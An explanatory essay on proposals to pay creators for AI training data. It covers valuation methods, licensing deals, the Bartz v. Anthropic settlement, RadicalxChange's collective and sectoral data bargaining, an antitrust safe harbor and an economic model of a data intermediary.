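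It would still have to divide the money within the group, and the mixture method doesn't help with that. RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026) predicts that payments would concentrate on data that measurably improves a model instead of spreading into "universal micro-payments." That may be true between groups, but within a group the easy rule is an equal split. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) examines that rule in an economic model with a high-quality and a low-quality creator. Without payment for data, the high-quality creator earns more relative to the quality of the work. With an equal split, the low-quality creator does, because better work costs more to make but brings in the same payment. Paying by quality removes this reversal, but someone then has to judge each person's work, which the mixture method was meant to avoid.

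The society would also have to find its members. Kandpal and Raffel point out that most web pages carry no machine-readable record of who wrote them or where to send money. The $100 in the invented example is also based on a group of 100,000 writers. If 20 million people split the same money, each would get 50 cents, which is below even ASCAP's minimum for a direct deposit.

### What the text cost to write, and what developers have paid

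Kandpal and Raffel estimate what it would cost to pay people to write the training data again. They assume that a worker writes 30 words a minute, with almost no time to think, for $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. At that rate, a 70,000-word novel would cost $150 and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560. The *Britannica*'s publisher actually spent about $32 million on the fifteenth edition, not counting printing.

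Even with these low figures, they estimate that the data for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024 would generally have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models. They put the ratio at 300 for GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3. They also estimate that the data would have cost more than a tenth of annual revenue for eight of the ten developers they looked at, and more than a full year's revenue for three.

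These figures show how much work the developers got for free, but a replacement cost is not a market price. A buyer will pay no more than the data will earn, however long it took to write, and at some of these prices no one would commission it. The writers have already done the work, usually for other reasons, and can license the same text to several developers. The estimate also values every word equally, so a page of spam costs as much to replace as a page of a textbook. It is better evidence that contributors did substantial work than of how much they should be paid.

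Actual deals give some evidence of prices. Jia, Oala and colleagues collected 73 publicly known deals for *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026). Only 16 had disclosed amounts, which totaled about $677 million. Six of the 73 mentioned sharing revenue with the people who made the data, and the only one of those six with a known amount paid $2,500. They add that Reddit had taken in $203 million from data licenses by early 2024 and passed none of it to the volunteers who wrote the posts.

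With 57 amounts missing, nobody can work out a going rate from this list, and some contracts may include payments to creators that the parties never announced. The known deals also cover different things. Sag notes that Reddit doesn't own the copyright in its users' posts, so its buyers seem to be paying mainly for reliable access. Sag also notes that some news deals cover summaries of current articles in a chatbot's answers. The prices depend at least as much on who controls access and who could sue as on how useful the text is to a model.

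The largest payment to authors did not put a price on training either. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued Anthropic for downloading their books from two pirate libraries, and the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of $1.5 Billion Proposed Class Action Settlement* puts this at about $3,000 per work before fees and costs. The law firm Bricker Graydon's guide, *Good News for Anthropic Class Claimants* (2026), counts about 500,000 works.

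The judge, William Alsup, had treated the training itself as fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Settlement Resets Balance of Power for Content Creators* (2025), he did not extend that protection to books taken from pirate sites. On that reasoning, a developer that had bought the same books would have owed the authors nothing more for training on them. The $3,000 is therefore the price of settling a piracy claim rather than a measure of a book's value to a model.

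### The Anthropic memo

The same lawsuit revealed an internal Anthropic memo from the summer of 2021, "An Economic Model for Compensating Data Producers." According to RadicalxChange's 2026 essay, the memo warned that large companies were training AI on the labor of scattered people, keeping the profits and gradually making that labor obsolete. It predicted that if nothing changed, creators would try to restrict access to their work and governments would crack down, probably on AI in general.

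The memo proposed giving data producers a fraction of the profits from the model they helped train. The model would be something like a company, with contributors holding equity in proportion to their contributions. Companies would start doing this voluntarily, then it would become normal and eventually a legal right. The memo called this "a sort of 'guaranteed basic capital' for the machine age."

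Accounts differ on who wrote the memo. In March 2026, RadicalxChange's *Anthropic's Unsealed Memo Validates Data Dignity* attributed it to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The foundation's later essay says the author is unknown and that Amodei, co-founder Chris Olah and researcher Andy Jones wrote notes in the margins. Weyl and Castro Fernandez refer to documents "from" Olah and Amodei. A plan written by the chief executive would be stronger evidence of the company's thinking than one he commented on, but on any of these accounts, Anthropic's leaders took the idea seriously within months of founding the company.

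Weyl and Castro Fernandez go further and say that the documents show industry leaders have known since 2021 that cheap ways to price data exist. RadicalxChange's two accounts describe an ownership arrangement but no method for measuring contributions. Equity still requires one, because someone has to decide how many shares each contributor gets. Contributors with shares gain if the model does well, but they may wait years for a dividend if the developer spends everything it earns on computing. No AI company has adopted the plan. RadicalxChange attributes this largely to the disadvantage a company would face if it paid contributors and its competitors did not.

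### Public equity

RadicalxChange separately proposes public equity, which would give society as a whole a stake in AI whether or not a given person's work went into it. In one version, a developer would name a price for its most capable model, pay a regular fee to a public fund based on that price, and accept that someone else could take over the model by paying the price. A developer that named a low price would pay a smaller fee but risk losing the model for too little. Taiwan used a system of this kind for land from 1954 to 1977, with the state as the only possible buyer. The foundation concedes that the proposal has a serious weakness, because the highest bidder for an AI model may be whoever can extract the most revenue from it, which the public may not want at all.

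The foundation would keep the public's stake in a collective fund. It points to Russia in the 1990s, where the state gave citizens shares in its enterprises and well-connected buyers soon acquired them cheaply. Contributors' shares could be bought up in the same way, especially if each person's holding were worth about $100. The essay does not explain what would prevent this.

Politicians and companies have shown more interest in public equity than in paying contributors. RadicalxChange cites a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would move half the equity of the largest AI developers into a fund paying every American a dividend. *A Share of the Rent* (Cellini, October 2026) reported that Anthropic had said it would put 5% of its shares into a fund for the public benefit, and that Elon Musk had promised every American child a share in SpaceX. None of these plans requires working out what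 a piece of data is worth. Under the Sanders bill, a novelist whose books trained a model would get the same dividend as someone who had never published anything.

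## Bargaining with AI developers as a group

Even with an agreed way to price data, nobody gets paid unless developers have a reason to pay. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that journalists, researchers and artists have to negotiate together to create that reason. The paper also sets out the economic theory behind its proposals. Matt Prewitt is president of the RadicalxChange Foundation.

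The theory starts from the fact that information can be expensive to produce but costs almost nothing to copy. Suppose a newspaper spends $50,000 finding out why a bridge closed. If ten other sites repeat the findings, they can undercut the newspaper and one another until the price is close to zero. Readers benefit, but the newspaper never recovers its $50,000 and has less reason to investigate the next closure.

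Producers have therefore always needed something to limit competition. Vincent and colleagues list copyright and patents, secrecy, public funding, monopoly, and the difficulty of extracting insights from large amounts of material. They argue that AI weakens the first and last of these protections. A chatbot can search documents that no person has time to read and retell the newspaper's findings in new words, which copyright doesn't protect. Once everyone can analyze the same public information, those with the most money to act on it gain the most. They warn of an extreme case, a "capital singularity," in which a few actors, or only one, hold most financial and informational power.

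The first half of this argument is standard economics, but the second is more speculative. The prediction of extreme concentration relies on the claim that companies are always stronger combined than apart, which many failed mergers contradict. There is better evidence that AI can reduce the supply of new information. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi et al., 2026) cites studies showing that traffic to Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, fell significantly after ChatGPT and similar systems appeared. Those programmers worked for free, though, so the decline is weak evidence about prices.

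Joint bargaining would restrict access to information again. Representatives would hold information for a large group and release it on agreed terms, instead of leaving each member to keep it secret or give it away. This deliberately raises the price above the cost of copying, so some people who could have used the information for free will go without it, as also happens with copyright.

Vincent and colleagues consider two alternatives to bargaining: regulation and open models. They expect regulation to fall short because AI companies have political influence, rules adapt slowly, and governments struggle to coordinate across borders. Regulation also wouldn't pay anyone to report on a small town. Open models, which anyone can download, would spread power only if they kept up with the best private ones, and even then the people with the most computing power could do the most with them.

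Developers are unlikely to start paying on their own. In the earlier example of a $1 billion model, a developer that paid the $200 million its data was worth would have that much less to spend on computing than a rival that trained on the same text for free. RadicalxChange concludes that the market cannot produce payment by itself, even if every developer would accept paying as long as all the others did. An industry-wide contract would remove the disadvantage of paying, but it would have to cover developers in other countries too. Coordinating across borders is therefore a difficulty for joint bargaining as well as for regulation.

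### From data coalitions to sectoral data bargaining

RadicalxChange first proposed collective bargaining for almost everyone who uses the internet. Its *Data Freedom Act* describes data as a form of digital labor and proposes coalitions that would negotiate over its use. Prewitt's essay *A View Of The Future Of Our Data*, written as if from 2022, imagines the result. People would choose a coalition for its outlook, such as strict privacy, support for research or the highest income. They would vote on its decisions and could leave for another. Large companies would have to negotiate with a coalition before using data about any of its members. If a coalition couldn't agree on terms with Slack, the workplace messaging service, its members couldn't use Slack.

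No legislature passed such a law. Henderson and Prewitt (2023), in *Data Coalitions & Escrow Agents*, acknowledge that coalitions struggled without one. They blame a race to the bottom, which occurs because one person's data reveals much about friends and relatives, so selling it lowers the value of the data they hold back. They suggest building coalitions first and seeking government support once the coalitions are large enough to attract it.

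By 2025 the foundation had turned to sectoral data bargaining, in which a whole industry negotiates together. News publishers, for example, already have trade associations and articles to license. RadicalxChange's *EU Data Union Strategy*, a submission to the European Union, proposed that union representatives set prices and licensing terms for an entire sector. The published abstract by Vincent and colleagues focuses on small and medium-sized producers, who have the least power on their own.

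The negotiator would be a trusted data intermediary, an organization that manages data for its producers and bargains on their behalf. It would control who could use the data, how much and at what price, using OpenMined's software for attribution-based control. Besides payment, it could negotiate limits on what a developer builds and require reports on how the developer uses the data. It could also train its own models.

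RadicalxChange's *Sectoral Data Bargaining* calls for every individual to have a right to opt out, but members who stay would not have a veto. Prewitt (2025), in *Three Pathways to Distributed Power in the AI Economy*, argues that an intermediary must sometimes override individual preferences, as a union does, because it cannot bargain for the group while obeying each member separately. Leaving would have limited effect, because an intermediary could cut off future access to a departing member's articles, but a model already trained on them would keep what it had learned.

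The latest version, *Toward Associational Data Rights* (Cochrane, Prewitt and colleagues, 2026), broadens the membership again by proposing Data Rights Associations for individuals, households, civil society institutions and small businesses. It argues that people help produce data even when they type a question into a chatbot. Technology companies would have a legal duty to bargain with these associations in good faith, and a neutral arbitrator would resolve deadlocks.

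### The choirs and the newsrooms

RadicalxChange has helped with two pilots. For the first, the artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst composed a songbook for training AI. *My Voice, Your Voice, Our Voice* (2024) describes how 15 community choirs from across the UK recorded it. IRCAM, a French music research institute, and engineers at the AI company Stability AI helped the artists train models for *The Call*, an exhibition that opened at the Serpentine gallery in London in fall 2024.

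Serpentine Arts Technologies licenses the dataset's 483 recordings for machine learning research and development. Its *Dataset Card for UK Choral AI Dataset* forbids commercial use without a separate license negotiated with the gallery's intermediary. Future Art Ecosystems' *Pioneering a Trusted Data Intermediary for AI Model Training* says the project has produced a legal and governance framework and hired a data steward to help the singers take part in decisions. It also mentions difficulties with participatory decisions and legal constraints.

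The choirs have a working dataset and a way to sell commercial rights, but none of these accounts names a developer that has bought them. Stability AI's engineers worked on the exhibition's models, but that doesn't show that the company paid for a license. The pilot is a useful test of how a group can govern recordings it made for the dataset. It tests bargaining power only weakly, because a music developer that dislikes the terms can train on other singing.

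In spring 2025, RadicalxChange's *Federated Data Bargaining with OpenMined* announced the second pilot, a prototype for news outlets with several unnamed media partners. An outlet installs a plugin for the publishing software WordPress and lets a trade association or another intermediary manage outside access to its articles. AI systems would fetch the articles when answering questions, so the intermediary could charge for new reporting or cut off access to it, but the plugin cannot take back articles that developers have already copied.

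RadicalxChange staff still called the project a prototype in MyData's *Saving Journalism with Sectoral Data Bargaining* (July 2025). The foundation currently says that it and OpenMined are still building the intermediary and "propose to make available" the tool. None of these accounts names an AI developer that has signed an agreement or paid.

The Reuters Institute reports that some publishers elsewhere have begun to negotiate jointly with AI companies, through bodies that range from national bargaining organizations to global coalitions that set standards. Large publishers such as the Associated Press and Axel Springer have often made their own deals. The Independent Media Association's *Collective Bargaining Project* lists what independent publishers want from online platforms, including access to ranking algorithms, technical support from platform staff and more prominence for original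 news. These are demands rather than agreed terms, and they mostly concern how readers find articles.

It is hard to find a signed contract with public terms between a group of producers and an AI developer. Writers won money as a group in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, but through a class action over pirated books. They could threaten the company with damages under existing law, whereas a coalition has to persuade a developer to pay for access it may already have.

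### The antitrust safe harbor

If 50 newspapers agree on the lowest price they will accept from an AI company, a court may treat the agreement as price-fixing. Vincent and colleagues think this risk may be the most basic obstacle to joint bargaining, because producers will not organize if they fear a lawsuit. They want competition authorities to issue guidance or rules that permit joint bargaining.

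RadicalxChange proposes a narrow safe harbor that would let qualifying groups of rights holders form joint negotiating bodies and bargain with the big AI developers, with binding arbitration if talks stall. The proposal's main precedent is the Capper-Volstead Act of 1922, which lets American farmers sell through cooperatives without breaking antitrust law. The foundation argues that stopping many small sellers from organizing does not protect competition when they face a few powerful buyers.

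The comparison with farmers is a stronger argument for allowing groups to organize than for expecting them to succeed. A dairy needs fresh milk every day, whereas an AI developer may already have copies of the articles a publisher threatens to withhold. Farmers also had an undisputed right to refuse a sale, while the courts are still deciding whether there is a right to refuse AI training.

RadicalxChange says the White House now openly recommends the missing rule, but the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is more cautious. It says Congress "should consider" letting rights holders negotiate payment together without antitrust liability, but that any such law "should not address when or whether such licensing is required." It also states the administration's view that training on copyrighted material is lawful, but leaves the question to the courts.

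The framework recommends neither a duty to bargain nor arbitration, and permission to negotiate is of little use to a group if developers can decline. Binding arbitration would give the group more power, but it could make a developer pay for something a court might let it use for free. RadicalxChange says its safe harbor would not require Congress to settle fair use, but an arbitrator would have to decide how much that unsettled question reduces the price, or assume an answer to it. The framework also refers to "rights holders," so it may not help people whose data has no copyright, such as the passers-by and chatbot users in Prewitt's broader proposals.

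Congress has not adopted even the narrower idea of letting news publishers bargain with dominant platforms. RadicalxChange notes that the Journalism Competition and Preservation Act, which would allow this, repeatedly passed the Senate Judiciary Committee but never reached a floor vote. According to the Recording Academy's *White House Proposes New National Framework for AI*, a competing proposal from Senator Marsha Blackburn would go further and exclude unauthorized training from fair use.

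### What a group can withhold

If training is fair use, a developer that has lawfully obtained a book needs no license to train on it, so a coalition of authors has little to sell. RadicalxChange replies that a court ruling for either side would cause problems. It says a broad ruling for developers would excuse later technologies that strain the law, while a ruling against them could expose companies that the United States considers essential to national security to trillions of dollars in damages.

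That is a prediction about how judges will rule, so a coalition can't base its budget on it. But the uncertainty gives developers some reason to settle. Dai and colleagues compare *Bartz* with *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which another judge accepted Meta's use of pirated books as fair use but said that better evidence from the authors might have changed the result. A developer could reasonably pay to avoid that risk. If higher courts eventually side with developers, authors would lose most of this leverage for their existing books, while a news publisher could still charge for prompt access to new articles.

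Even with strong copyright, a coalition faces the separate problem that outsiders can supply the same information. In the example of 200 articles about a bridge, suppose 150 publishers join a coalition and refuse to license their work. The developer can still learn the reopening date from the other 50. The coalition gains bargaining power over the date only when nearly every publisher that reported it has joined, and at that point any publisher that leaves can sell the information on its own.

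Vincent and colleagues suggest sector-wide agreements and barriers against "backdoor access." Henderson and Prewitt describe a cryptographic method for discouraging members from selling on the side. A coalition sends Alice a record with a proof of the statement "either this record is genuine or I am Alice." Alice knows she didn't create the proof, so she trusts the record. If she sends both to Bob, he can't rule out that she forged them, so he has to ask the coalition for a guarantee. This method could protect private medical records, which a buyer can't easily check, but not a novel, because a developer can train on the words without proof that they're genuine.

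In 2025, Prewitt proposed concentrating on unique data that developers do not yet have. Henderson and Prewitt give mammograms as an example. They say the largest breast cancer datasets contain 3 to 5 million images, while hospitals and laboratories hold many billions that privacy rules prevent them from pooling. An intermediary could let a developer train on these images without receiving copies. Prewitt concedes that such specialized data is unlikely to be critical to the best general models, but it could help a smaller model compete in one field. Unique data is a more believable source of bargaining power than a boycott over old text, but it favors hospitals over the novelists and forum users whose work developers have already copied.

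### Who would gain from joint prices

A joint price could strengthen the companies it is meant to restrain. If a news coalition charged every developer $200 million, Google could pay but a university laboratory could not. Vincent and colleagues suggest free licenses with an exception for market leaders, so only the largest companies would have to negotiate. The coalition would also need to stop a small licensee from training a model on the free data and passing the benefit to a large company. Vincent and colleagues note that AI companies already try to train on the outputs of their rivals' models.

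Vincent and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that collective action could also produce a "labor cartel," which would be unhealthy for markets. An industry-wide body that controlled unique medical data might charge too much or shut out some researchers. Arbitration could limit its prices if the arbitrator considered outsiders' interests as well as those of the two parties.

Intermediaries may also keep much of the money. In the MyData article, RadicalxChange's staff warn that private startups offering these services take a large share of revenue and are likely to sell themselves to bigger companies. They instead want free software and an intermediary that answers to the publishers. Being a nonprofit is not enough by itself. RadicalxChange admits in *Solving the Social Dilemma* that bargaining bodies are open to corruption and need close monitoring.

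Cochrane and colleagues propose that a regulator certify intermediaries and that intermediaries owe their members legal duties of care and loyalty. Those duties could help a journalist challenge an intermediary that took a secret payment from a developer. They would not determine how an honest intermediary should split $10 million between an investigative reporter and someone who rewrote her report. If the reporter disliked the split, she could leave, but she would then have to bargain with the developer alone.

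### An intermediary that rewards original work

Dai and colleagues built an economic model of this market in which one AI company buys content from many creators, who can spend effort to make their work more accurate. The creators differ in how much a common trend or bias affects their work. Those it affects little are the original ones, and the others partly repeat one another.

A simplified case shows the main result. Suppose each unit of effort by a completely original creator adds $1,000 to the company's revenue, and $h$ units cost the creator $500h^2$ in time and trouble. One unit is best for society, creating $1,000 of value at a cost of $500. The table compares three systems. The figures for the last one assume that the intermediary has no running costs, that neither side has another way to profit, and that they have equal bargaining power.

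| | Free use | Strong property rights | Intermediary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creator's effort | 0 | 0.5 units | 1 unit |
| Value to the AI company | $0 | $500 | $1,000 |
| Payment to the creator | $0 | $250 | $750 |
| Company's profit | $0 | $250 | $250 |
| Creator's gain after costs | $0 | $125 | $250 |

Under free use, the creator earns nothing and makes no effort. If the creator has property rights, the company has to pay, but it sets the price because it is the only buyer. It would have to offer $1,000 per unit to get a full unit of effort, which would leave it no profit, so it offers $500 and gets half the effort.

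Dai and colleagues find that effort falls less when creators are less original. In a very large market of similar creators, it falls to about 79% of the best level, compared with 50% for an original creator. They call this difference an "originality penalty," though the company doesn't necessarily pay original creators less per unit. Extra effort on the 200th report about the bridge adds little value, so the company's low price does less damage there than to an original investigation.

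The intermediary sets the price that encourages effort separately from how the money is divided. In the example, it pays the creator $1,000 per unit, which leads the creator to produce the full unit, and then subtracts a fixed $250 so that the company also gains. When there are many creators, it also stops those whose work overlaps from undercutting one another.

This result rests on the strong assumptions that the intermediary knows how original each creator is, can observe effort or a reliable measure of quality, and has no interests of its own, so it cannot keep the money. It also assumes that creators write only for payment from the AI company, which makes free use look worse than it would for a novelist with readers or a scientist with a salary. Dai and colleagues call the scheme a benchmark, not a finished policy.

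Dai and colleagues also assume that creators have bargaining power. Their model shows how a group could use that power well, but not how it would get it. Without it, the intermediary could still get the creator in the example to put in the full unit of effort, but the creator would only cover costs and the company would keep the entire $500 gain. They also leave open whether creators would join voluntarily or the law would have to make them. Compulsory membership would stop publishers from undercutting the group, but it would conflict with the right to opt out that RadicalxChange wants to protect.
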